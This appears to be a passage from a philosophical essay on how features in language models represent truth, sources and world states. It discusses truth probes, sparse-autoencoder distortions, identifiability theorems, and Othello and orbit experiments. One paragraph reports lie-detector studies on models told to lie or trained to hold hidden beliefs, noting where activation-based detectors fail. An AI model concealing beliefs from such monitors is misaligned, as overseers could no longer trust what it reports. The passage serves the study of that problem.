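How equivocal the feature is depends on the proportion of pupils to observers. If there are equal numbers of each, truth is needed to explain a quarter of the pairs, teaching is needed to explain another quarter, and either can explain the other half. If only one writer in ten is an observer, teaching is needed for 81 per cent of pairs and truth for 1 per cent. The feature might count as equivocal even then, since Ryder sets no threshold.

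### Probes for truth

Researchers have looked for representations of truth in language models, mostly by training probes on statements whose truth value they know. If the true statements in the training data also share some other property, a probe can be accurate by detecting that property instead of truth. To find out which it detects, researchers have to test it on true statements that lack the property or false statements that have it.

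Negation is a simple way to do this. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a type of probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had introduced. They trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using LLaMA 30b's activations, on topics such as cities, animals and companies. On scientific facts, a topic missing from the probes' training data, accuracy was 81 to 83 per cent, depending on the layer. On negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it fell to between 37 and 41 per cent.

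These scores are below chance, so the probes were responding to something whose correlation with truth tends to reverse under negation. A probe that responded only to whether a statement's main terms go together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do, would give the same answer after "not" was added, so its accuracy would fall from 81 per cent to 19 per cent. The actual scores lie between 19 and 50 per cent, which suggests that the probes had learned a mixture. Levinstein and Herrmann then added affirmative versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They conclude that the probes probably weren't finding a representation of truth.

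#### Truth and probable text

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets to separate truth from one of its correlates, the probability of the text. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text correlate at 0.85. For the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country.

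They also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely last tokens in text that made no factual claims. These probes did well on datasets where true statements tended to be more probable, but worse than chance on some datasets where they did not. By contrast, probes trained on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", transferred to a very different subject. When the training data included both "larger than" and "smaller than", the probes for the two larger models were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. So these models contain information related to truth beyond how probable a statement is.

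A small calculation shows why it helps to train on statements and their opposites. Suppose activations have one coordinate for truth, with values of ±1, and one for association, with values of ±3. In affirmative statements the two always agree, so true statements are at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3). The simplest probe Marks and Tegmark used takes the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, here (2, 6). The false statement "Paris is not in France" is at (−1, 3), and its score is:

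2 × (−1) + 6 × 3 = 16

The score is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true. If half of the training statements are negated, association is +3 for half of the true statements and −3 for the other half, and likewise for the false ones. Association then averages to zero in both groups, which leaves the direction (2, 0). The same statement now scores −2, so the probe correctly classifies it as false.

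This removes only the correlates that the training data separate from truth. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from related properties such as "commonly believed" and "verifiable". Their data contain few if any claims like the one about the tongue, so the results can't show whether the feature represents what is true or what is taught.

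#### Consistency doesn't select truth

Another approach avoids labels and looks for a property of truth itself, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea in contrast-consistent search. The method turns each question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and trains a probe p to minimise:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

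The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second pushes the smaller one towards zero, so that the probe doesn't output 0.5 for everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this objective perfectly. For example, both terms are zero if a probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 when the question has an even number of letters and 0 when it has an odd number, and does the reverse for "no". The taught answer would therefore satisfy the objective as well as the truth does.

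The property a probe finds in practice depends on what is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews no better than chance. Several sorted the prompts by the added word instead. When the researchers added a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative, from a person called Alice, the methods sorted the prompts by her opinion and not by the review. In another test, the prompt only described Alice's general views about how to classify texts. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search learned her opinion on the relevant texts, though they differed from the others only in their random starting values.

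The model still represented whether a review was positive or negative, but the probe confused this with Alice's opinion. A plot of the model's activations showed two large clusters for Alice's opinions, with smaller clusters inside them for positive and negative reviews.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also requires a belief-like representation to be coherent as well as accurate, and to work across logical combinations. A method that measures a model's belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two claims joined by "and". Probes that fail on negation would not meet this standard. But a schoolbook can be coherent and mistaken, so these requirements don't separate truth from a consistent body of teaching either.

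#### Why a model might learn to separate true from false

A more recent result concerns training history, on which Ryder's theory depends. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual associations, then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false statements along a direction in its activations, which lowered its loss on later tokens. They report evidence of a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

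In Ryder's terms, the natural source of this correlation is the reliability of the text. An early mistake in a passage is a sign that the writer is careless or joking, so more mistakes are likely to follow. The feature might therefore represent the passage's reliability, and the truth of each statement would only be a sign of that reliability.

The standard of reliability might also be agreement with what the model has memorised, rather than truth. The toy network classified new statements by whether they fit associations it had already memorised. If most real writers repeat the claim about the tongue, a language model will presumably memorise it, and might then represent a passage that denies it as unreliable. Researchers could test this with widely repeated falsehoods, which the direction should classify as true if the mechanism works as it does in the toy network.

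#### What the latest tests separate

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes how far the failures on negation generalise. It proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, and examines this with models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. Marks and Tegmark's results also suggest that model size matters. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions in their 13-billion-parameter model, but along the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) criticise three assumptions behind existing methods and propose a probe with more than two classes, so a statement needn't count as either true or false.

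Better performance on negation doesn't carry over to every case where truth and its correlates differ. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested did not reliably flag the falsehoods. The probes did worst when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, a setup that prevented them from using differences between the prompts. The researchers call for training data that separate truth from the concepts that usually accompany it.

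Lie detectors face a related problem, because researchers usually don't know what a model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors on models told to lie and on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which Cooney confirmed by reading the models' written reasoning. On the simpler test, with models told to lie, all four detectors improved as models became more capable, across 31 models. On the models with hidden beliefs, the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. The fourth, which read the written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, although Cooney attributes this partly to having selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning.

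None of these failures shows that a model's own feature is confused. A probe is a separate learner, tuned on data that researchers choose. If those data don't separate truth from association, the probe may find a mixture of two features that the model uses separately. When a probe succeeds on data that separate truth from a correlate, the model's activations must carry information that distinguishes the two. But the probe may still be relying on another correlate that the test didn't separate from truth. Its success also doesn't show whether training tuned a feature to truth or whether truth can merely be worked out from several other features.

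### How sparse autoencoders distort correlated features

Correlations can also distort the features found by sparse autoencoders, which don't use labels. David Chanin and colleagues have described two ways this happens, and both occur in simple examples.

The first is absorption, from *A is for Absorption* (2024). It occurs when one feature is active only alongside a broader one. Suppose a model has a direction p for Paris and a perpendicular direction c for the Louvre, each of length one. Its activations are p on most passages about Paris and p + c on passages about the Louvre. An autoencoder with the items p and c would reconstruct both correctly, but it would need two active items, with a total strength of 2, for a passage about the Louvre.

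If we replace c with a single item that points along p + c, that item can reconstruct the Louvre passages alone, with a strength of √2 (about 1.41), while the Paris item stays off. This solution is equally accurate but sparser, so training favors it. The encoder can switch off the Paris item by measuring activity along p − c, which is 1 on ordinary Paris passages and 0 on passages about the Louvre.

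The dictionary would then contain an item that looks like a Paris feature but doesn't respond to passages about the Louvre. Someone who took this item as the vehicle might conclude that it represents Paris apart from the Louvre, or that the model lacks information about where the Louvre is. But in this example the model's own Paris direction is fully active on those passages. Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in real dictionaries, where items that seemed to track a word's first letter didn't respond to certain words starting with that letter.

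The second distortion is hedging, from *Feature Hedging* (2025). It occurs when the dictionary has too few items for the model's features and some of those features are correlated. Suppose the model has separate directions, t and s, for statements that are true and statements that schools teach, but the autoencoder has only one item. Let the item switch on exactly when a statement is true. The autoencoder can also add a constant to every reconstruction. The item's best direction is then the average activation when it is on minus the average when it is off:

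d = t + [P(taught | true) − P(taught | false)] × s

If schools teach 90 per cent of the true statements in the data and 10 per cent of the false ones, the item is d = t + 0.8s. If truth and being taught in schools were independent, the item would be t alone. If schools mostly taught falsehoods, the coefficient of s would be negative. The mixing here comes from the penalty on inaccurate reconstruction, not from the pressure for sparsity.

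A researcher might call this item equivocal between truth and teaching, even though the model represents them separately. So before applying Ryder's verdict to a feature, we need to know whether the mixture comes from the model's training or the autoencoder's. A larger dictionary reduces hedging but leaves more room for narrow items to absorb broad ones, so changing the size doesn't solve both problems.

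### Ways to separate the sources

The most direct remedy is to find cases in the training data where the sources differ. A prediction-based theorist can then ask which source the feature had to follow to lower the loss. Suppose a model gives a claim and its denial equal probability without the feature, and the feature can raise the probability of one of them to 0.8. This lowers the loss by about 0.68 bits when the writer makes the statement that became more probable, and raises it by about 1.32 bits when the writer makes the other.

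On a taught falsehood, nine pupils in ten repeat the falsehood. A feature that followed teaching would save about 0.48 bits on average:

0.9 × 0.68 − 0.1 × 1.32 ≈ 0.48

A feature that followed truth would have a loss of about 1.12 bits. On the other 90 per cent of questions the two features would do equally well. The questions on which truth and teaching differ are a minority here, but they are the only ones that favour either source, and they favour teaching.

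In other texts, the truth would predict the words better than common opinion does. An article about common misconceptions might say that the tongue has no taste zones, even though many readers learned at school that it does. A model that can tell such articles from schoolbooks could predict both better by keeping separate features for what most people say and what a careful writer says. The benefit may be small. If the sources differ in one passage in 10,000, and separating them reduces the prediction loss by 3 bits there, the average reduction is 0.0003 bits per passage. A model with limited capacity might use it for something more useful.

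Ryder can use these cases because they belong to the feature's history, and researchers could estimate their effects with influence functions. But if researchers train the model further on newly created data, the feature's content may change. This suits Buckner's theory, but for Ryder it would show only what the feature could come to represent.

#### Intervening on activations

Researchers can also change a feature and see how the model's output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave models statements about Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:", and shifted the activations along the directions their probes had found. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 meant no change and 1 meant that the model labelled a false statement true as confidently as it labelled a true one. With the simplest probe, trained on statements about cities and their negations, the score in LLaMA-2-13B was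 0.85 for shifting false statements towards true and 0.97 for the reverse.

But the direction that separates likely from unlikely text, which was a poor guide to truth, also scored 0.70 and 0.54. For statements about Spanish words, truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, so the test couldn't separate the two. A better experiment would use negated statements, where making a statement seem more probable should often have the opposite effect from making it seem true. To separate truth from what the model was taught, researchers would have to use falsehoods that it was taught.

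Usher and Eliasmith can use new test cases directly to determine what a feature represents, even cases that never arose in training. Interventions can help them check which direction in activation space carries a response. For Ryder, new cases and interventions are only evidence of what the feature represents, since an unfamiliar input or an edit may produce a response unrelated to what training tuned the feature to.

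#### What later layers do with the feature

A third remedy is to ask which source the later layers exploit. If a feature raises the probability of "sweet" after "The tip of the tongue tastes", the model is using it to continue the schoolbook's claim. If the same feature also helps the model predict which experiments will fail, the case that it represents truth is stronger. This approach fits Williams's exploitation requirement and Millikan's focus on a state's consumers.

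A feature in a language model lowers the loss only through what later layers do with it, so their past use of the feature is part of what explains its success. Ryder too can therefore appeal to how those layers used the feature while training was tuning it, but not to a use that an engineer introduced afterwards. Researchers could study the use during training with saved checkpoints.

Even if two sources always occur together in the training data, Ryder can still use causal explanation to determine which one a feature represents. Suppose that every article about Paris in the training data came from the same journalist. The city would explain why "Louvre" goes with "Seine", and the journalist would explain the long sentences and the favourite adjectives. According to Usher, Fodor thinks that separating such sources requires counterfactuals, and that a purely historical theory isn't entitled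 to use them. But Ryder already uses counterfactuals to say which property of a past stimulus activated a cell, so it seems reasonable to ask whether a different journalist would still have mentioned the Louvre and the Seine together. This question doesn't single out one source when both contributed to every sign the feature relies on. If the journalist also chose which museums to mention, the city and the journalist both explain why those names occur together, and the feature that links them is equivocal.

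## Whether prediction alone singles out one set of sources

The tests that separate truth from teaching, or a city from a journalist, start from a list of candidates that somebody has drawn up, but a model is trained on text without such a list. A model that predicts the text well may not have found the latent variables behind it (the factors that shape the text without appearing in it), because a different set of latent variables might predict the same text just as well. If so, even perfect prediction wouldn't determine which set the model's features represent.

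Statisticians call this a question of identifiability. Latent variables are identifiable if only one set of them fits the distribution of the data and some stated assumptions, or if all the sets that fit differ only in limited ways, such as in their units.

### Different sources behind the same data

The simplest failure involves two independent sources that follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose s₁ is the age of a city district, s₂ is its wealth, and two measurements depend on both:

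x₁ = 3s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + 3s₂

Now rotate the sources by 45 degrees to get two new variables:

r₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and r₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

These are also independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone who believed that r₁ and r₂ were the real sources could write each measurement as a mixture of them. On both accounts, each measurement has a variance of 10 and the two have a covariance of 6. Means, variances and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two accounts imply the same distribution of data, and even unlimited measurements could not show which was right.

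Other distributions can distinguish the original variables from the rotated ones. If age and wealth were each spread evenly over a range, a plot of the districts would fill a square. After the rotation the square becomes a diamond, and near its corners the value of one variable limits the value of the other, so r₁ and r₂ are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods that use differences like this to unmix sources. It can recover linearly mixed sources up to their order, sign and scale, as long as no more than one is Gaussian.

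If the mixing can be nonlinear, ICA needs extra assumptions to have a unique solution, whatever the distribution. For example, take a person's height percentile and their weight percentile among people of the same height. These are independent, because at every height the weight percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and together they determine the person's height and weight exactly. But the same is true of a person's weight percentile and their height percentile among people of the same weight. Neither pair is likely to match the genes and diets that made people tall or heavy.

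One common remedy is to add information, such as the time of each recording, and an assumption about how the sources vary with it. SINBAD's separate dendrites add another kind of information, since only a shared source can make them agree. But when the inputs share several sources, agreement doesn't determine how to divide them among cells. In Favorov and Kursun's simulation, every cell responded to its own mixture of the same 11 features.

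### The freedom in a next-token predictor

A language model's last layer scores each token with a dot product, which leaves a similar freedom. If the context vector is (2, 1) and the token vector is (1, 3), the score is:

2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5

Now replace every context vector (a, b) with (a + b, b), and every token vector (c, d) with (c, d − c). The two vectors become (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the score is still 5:

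3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5

The same holds for any pair of vectors, because (a + b)c + b(d − c) = ac + bd. More generally, if we multiply all the context vectors by any invertible matrix M and all the token vectors by the inverse of M's transpose, every score stays the same, and so do the probabilities and the training loss.

Suppose the first number in the original context vector measured how much a passage was about Paris, and the second how much it was about football. In the altered model, the first number also rises for football. Someone who examined only that number would think the model had confused the two subjects, although its predictions are exactly the same as before. Subtracting the second number from the first recovers the information about Paris. But the success of the predictions gives no reason to prefer the original axes.

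Distances can change too, which matters for structural theories. In the earlier example of three states and three towns, states a, b and c were 3, 4 and 5 units apart, in proportion to the distances between the towns. Suppose a is at (0, 0), b at (0, 3) and c at (−4, 3). The same change then increases the distance from a to b to about 4.2, leaves the distance from b to c at 4, and reduces the distance from a to c to about 3.2. The two states that were furthest apart are now the closest together, but the model's predictions haven't changed. A structural theorist could reply that the relations that matter are the ones the model uses, and that it uses different relations once the token vectors are altered. That seems right, but then distances in activation space are not by themselves the structure that the theory needs.

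### What perfect predictors have in common

The freedom has limits. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form make the same predictions, an invertible linear map turns one model's context vectors into the other's. The proof uses the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens, i and j. If h(x) is the vector for context x and u(i) is the vector for token i, then:

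ln [p(i | x) / p(j | x)] = (u(i) − u(j)) · h(x)

If two models assign the same probabilities, all these ratios are the same too. Suppose one model gives three tokens the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the context vector is (2, 1). The log ratios of the second and third tokens to the first are then 2 and 1. The altered model gives the tokens the vectors (0, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1), so its context vector (p, q) must satisfy p − q = 2 and q = 1, which makes it (3, 1). The same reasoning turns any context vector (a, b) into (a + b, b), so one linear map converts them all.

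The theorem requires enough variety among the tokens, a requirement Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. If each context vector has n numbers, there must be n linearly independent differences between token vectors, which requires at least n + 1 tokens. They consider this condition mild because networks that start from random weights will almost never violate it.

They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. After allowing for linear maps, the last layers were much more similar across models than three earlier layers were. The theorem applies only approximately here, since the four models don't make identical predictions. It also applies only to the last layer, whereas researchers often look for features in the middle layers.

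In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) removed the diversity condition and allowed the two models' vectors to differ in length. They proved that two models make the same predictions exactly when suitable linear maps connect the parts of their vectors that affect the scores. The remaining parts can differ in any way. For example, suppose the context vectors have a third number, and every token vector has a zero in that position. The third number could record how many commas the passage contains, and a probe would find it, but it would never change a prediction. On Ryder's theory, such a feature would have no content, because there would be no success for it to explain.

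Their second result is about linear probes. Suppose a linear probe can read off from one model how it would answer if someone added "Is the text written in English?" to a passage. Under suitable conditions, a linear probe can do the same for every model that makes the same predictions. So a model's predictions can determine whether a linear probe for some question will succeed, but not which direction the probe will use.

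Their analysis doesn't mention latent variables. In many models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the part of the space that affects predictions, this happens exactly when one log ratio is a constant multiple of the other in every context:

ln [p(easy) / p(easiest)] = β ln [p(lucky) / p(luckiest)]

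This is a fact about the probabilities of words, and the same equation could hold for four meaningless strings. So a defender of the text-only position can explain why good predictors have such similar geometry without appealing to writers or the world.

Trained models also seem more alike than their predictions require. Plots often show parallel differences in the full space, even though models with large distortions that obscure these differences could make the same predictions. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may favour some of these equivalent models over others. Ryder could welcome this, since in his theory a machine's design principles help to determine what its products represent. But a training algorithm that favours certain axes would favour them whatever the text, so the preference isn't evidence that those axes match the sources.

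### From learned variables to true ones

The theorems so far relate one model to another. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) point out that such theorems don't establish how either model relates to the variables that produced the data. They prove a result about those variables for classifiers, which are networks trained to assign labels, with the same kind of loss as language models.

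Their assumptions are strong. Each class has a central point, v, on a sphere. The latent variables of each example, z, form another point on the sphere, with probability proportional to exp(κ v · z), so z tends to lie near v, and κ controls how tightly the examples cluster. A continuous process then turns z into an image or other input, and different points always produce different inputs. If the class centres are varied enough and the network reaches the lowest possible loss, its representation is a linear function of z.

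The reason is close to the one behind Roeder and colleagues' theorem. For two equally common classes, i and j, the assumed distribution implies:

ln [p(i | z) / p(j | z)] = κ (v(i) − v(j)) · z

This has the same form as a language model's log ratios, with the true latent variables in place of the context vector. In effect, the theorem treats the world as a second softmax model, and two softmax models that give the same probabilities must be linearly related.

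Reizinger and colleagues tested this on artificial data. With five latent variables and 100 classes, a linear map from the learned representation accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variance in the true variables. It accounted for 82.1 per cent with 20 latent variables, and 65.5 per cent with five variables but much tighter clusters. They also trained networks to classify the shapes of objects in computer-generated pictures. The objects' size wasn't part of the task, but a linear readout of one network's representation predicted it with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a readout of the raw pixels.

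The result still depends on treating z as the true variables. Suppose someone describes the same pictures using a nonlinear function of z instead, and adjusts the description of how the pictures are made to compensate. The pictures and labels haven't changed, so the network will learn the same representation, but that representation is not a linear function of the new variables. The assumption about how z clusters rules out this alternative description. For ordinary text, nobody knows which assumption of this kind is correct.

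Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, come closer to language models, with a theorem about next-token prediction. They assume that text comes from discrete concepts, c, which produce both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(c) p(x | c) p(y | c)

In this equation, the concepts screen off the context from the next token, much as being a bird screens off having a beak from having feathers. Other variables also satisfy the equation, so screening off alone doesn't single out the concepts. For example, the context itself satisfies it, because once the whole context is known, it provides no further information about the next token.

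Under further conditions, they prove that the context vector is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities:

h(x) ≈ A [ln p(c | x)] + b

The square brackets hold one entry for every combination of concept values. If the only concepts were the city (Paris or London) and the genre (guidebook or match report), there would be four entries. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, there would be more than a million. A typical context vector has far fewer numbers than that, so it couldn't preserve every entry separately.

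Besides diversity, the theorem requires the context and the next token together to leave almost no doubt about the concepts. It also requires a large enough set of tokens that each imply almost the same probabilities for the concepts on their own. "Seine" and "Thames" would not both belong to such a set. If 90 per cent of texts with "Seine" are about Paris and 90 per cent of those with "Thames" are about London, the probabilities the two tokens imply for each city differ by 0.8. The condition doesn't have to hold for every token, but the tokens most informative about a subject are the ones that break it. Finally, once the context is known, the choice among tokens in the set must make little difference to the concepts' log probabilities.

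The matrix A can mix the concepts in any way, so the theorem doesn't determine which direction belongs to which concept. To find the directions, Liu and colleagues used 27 concepts for which other researchers had built contrasting pairs that differ in only one respect. They trained a linear classifier for each concept. In Llama and Pythia models, each classifier lined up well with the difference within its own concept's pairs and much less with the differences for other concepts. They also looked for the sparse-autoencoder feature that best matched each concept, and the average correlation was below 0.8 for all four types of autoencoder they tried. They leave for future work how to unmix a representation into the probabilities of single concepts. In these tests, people had already chosen the concepts when they built the pairs.

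### Networks trained on known sources

Artificial data let researchers compare a network's features with the process that produced its training data. Liu and colleagues generated data from binary latent variables that influenced one another, then trained a model to predict one observed variable from the others. The more observed variables there were, the more accurately linear classifiers could recover the latent variables from the model's representation. This fits their theorem, because more observations leave less uncertainty about the latent variables.

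Other researchers have used hidden Markov processes, in which a hidden state changes at random and produces a token at each step. Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B, and that A produces the token "1" 80 per cent of the time and B only 20 per cent. An ideal observer who starts with even odds and receives a "1" will conclude that the state was A with a probability of 80 per cent. If the state then switches one time in ten, the probability that it is now A is:

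0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The observer's probabilities for the hidden states make up a belief state. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on tokens from such processes. For one process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal pattern in the triangle, and a linear map from the network's activations reproduced it. In another process, some belief states imply the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. The combined activations of several layers still distinguished these belief states, so the networks had retained more information than they needed to predict the next token.

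But the researchers knew the hidden process and used it to fit the linear map. A later paper, *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), studied processes that can be described more compactly than any ordinary hidden Markov model allows. The activations of trained networks matched the more compact description. The geometry of a network's activations can therefore match an efficient summary of the past that isn't a set of probabilities for ordinary hidden states.

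#### Othello boards

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) provided some of the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board. They read the board from its activations with nonlinear probes, and when they edited the activations to change a square, the network's predicted legal moves changed to match the edited board. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) then found that linear probes also worked if they classified each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

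Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two classifications, and both support perfect prediction. But neither is a linear function of the other, because the same black disc changes from "mine" to "theirs" after each move. Researchers who had tried only linear probes for colour might have concluded that the network had no good representation of the board. Relative ownership is convenient because the rules are the same for both players when the board is described that way.

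Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to several other language-model architectures and again found evidence of board features. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained Othello models further to output whole boards, and some of the boards were wrong but allowed the same next moves as the correct ones. We would expect this if the models had grouped positions partly by their legal moves. Two positions with the same legal moves can lead to different games later, so a perfect predictor of whole games would have to distinguish them, but a model that predicts the next move well may distinguish them only weakly.

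#### Planets

Usher objected in 2004 that SINBAD might learn more than people can. As an example, he doubted that people could "predict the solar planetary system" merely by observing the planets' trajectories, without computers or knowledge of the laws of gravity.

In a similar experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions well, then fine-tuned it on a few examples to output the forces on the planets. When they searched for a formula that fitted its outputs, they got incorrect formulas that changed with the sample of solar systems, rather than Newton's law of gravity. They concluded that the model had learned to predict orbits without acquiring a general disposition to use Newtonian mechanics.

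*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replies that the outcome depends on how researchers set up the transformer. When the researchers made its treatment of space smoother and its predictions more stable, the transformer learned something like Kepler's description and fitted an ellipse to the past orbit. After they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of forces instead.

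Two methods give the same predictions for a single planet orbiting a star. One fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions, and the other calculates the star's pull and moves the planet forward a little at a time. Gravity explains why both succeed, but a network that only fits ellipses may have no state that varies with force, and so nothing that could represent force. Neither method can recover every latent variable. For example, a planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so even very accurate predictions of its path wouldn't reveal its mass.

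### When different mechanisms predict the same text

In the orbital case, one mechanism produced the data and two methods could predict them. Two different mechanisms can also produce the same data. Suppose that writers answer a yes-or-no question one after another. In the first mechanism, the question has a hidden tendency, p, the probability that any writer answers yes. It is fixed for that question and was equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The writers never read one another's answers.

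In the second mechanism, a box starts with one "yes" note and one "no" note. Each writer draws a note at random, repeats its answer, and puts the note back along with a copy. The question has no hidden tendency, and the writers agree only because they copy.

These mechanisms give every sequence of answers the same probability. (The second is a version of what mathematicians call Pólya's urn.) For example, the chance that the first two writers both say yes is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 with the box, and the average of p² over all values of p is also 1/3. After k yeses in n answers, both mechanisms give the same probability for another yes:

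p(yes) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

A perfect predictor therefore only needs to keep count. Its predictive state, the set of all pasts that imply the same probabilities for the future, is the same in both cases. Nothing in these texts shows whether the writers copied, unlike in the earlier example, where a guidebook's mistakes showed which writers had copied it.

Two models trained on the two sets of texts could end up with identical weights. On Ryder's theory, the feature that keeps count would represent the question's hidden tendency in one model and, presumably, the contents of the box in the other, because different things explained its success in each. Nobody seems to have drawn this consequence, though it follows fairly directly. Ryder already accepts the same result for people who grow up with water and people who grow up with XYZ, so the example doesn't refute him. But if he is right, researchers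 can't always discover a feature's content from the model and its training texts. They may also need to know how people came to write those texts.

The claim that a unit represents a mechanism can also mean either that the unit stands for whatever produced the data or that the model captures how the mechanism works. Ryder's theory can support the first reading, on which a unit can stand for its source just as a child's thought about water stands for H₂O although the child knows no chemistry. The second reading is false in this example, because nothing in the model corresponds to copying rather than to a hidden tendency. On structural theories such as Kiefer and Hohwy's, the two models would have the same content, which couldn't include the details that distinguish the box from the tendency.

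An intervention can make the two mechanisms give different predictions. Suppose one writer has honestly answered yes and another no, and somebody then pays a third to say yes. If writers copy from the box, the paid answer adds another "yes" note, and the probability that the next writer says yes is 3/5. If they answer independently, the paid answer is no evidence about the tendency, and the probability is 1/2. If training texts described enough such episodes and what happened afterwards, distinguishing copying from independent judgment would improve a model's predictions. Real text contains some material of this kind, such as reports of hoaxes and corrections, but probably too little to separate every pair of mechanisms.

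### Convergence between models

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that many models may independently arrive at similar representations because they are representing the same reality. According to Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Huh and colleagues' evidence comes from kernel alignment. Researchers calculate how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then check whether the same pairs are similar in two models. Huh and colleagues found that alignment grew as models became larger and more capable, even between models with different architectures and between text and image models.

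Landau and Keren reply that alignment doesn't solve the disjunction problem, since two well-aligned networks could both mistake horses in poor light for dogs. They think the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To support a stronger claim, researchers would have to identify the vehicles in each model, explain how those vehicles contribute to success and failure, and trace what later parts of the model do with them.

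There is also some doubt about how much convergence has occurred. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 reply by Gröger and colleagues, who prove that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported alignments disappeared, but some similarities of a more local kind remained. They call this an "Aristotelian" alternative to the Platonic view.

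The theorems about prediction weaken the argument in another way. Two text models that make the same predictions must have linearly related last layers, whatever produced the text. If both trained on overlapping collections, the words they had in common are enough to explain their convergence. They would converge just as well if those words repeated a falsehood, such as the schoolbook claim about the tongue.

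Alignment also does not pick out individual features. If we rotate all of a model's activations by 45 degrees, the dot product between any two of them stays the same. Two models can therefore have perfect kernel alignment even if no unit in one responds like any unit in the other. The matched linear maps described earlier can also reduce alignment without changing any prediction.

Alignment between text models and image models is more interesting, because their inputs can be separate, as they are in CLIP. But articles about Paris and photographs of it reflect human interests as well as the city, since writers and photographers tend to choose the same landmarks and ignore the same ordinary streets. Comparing text models with models trained only on satellite images would reduce this overlap, because satellites photograph ordinary streets as readily as landmarks. If alignment remained strong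 for places that people rarely photograph but sometimes describe, the city would explain it better than a shared human interest in landmarks.
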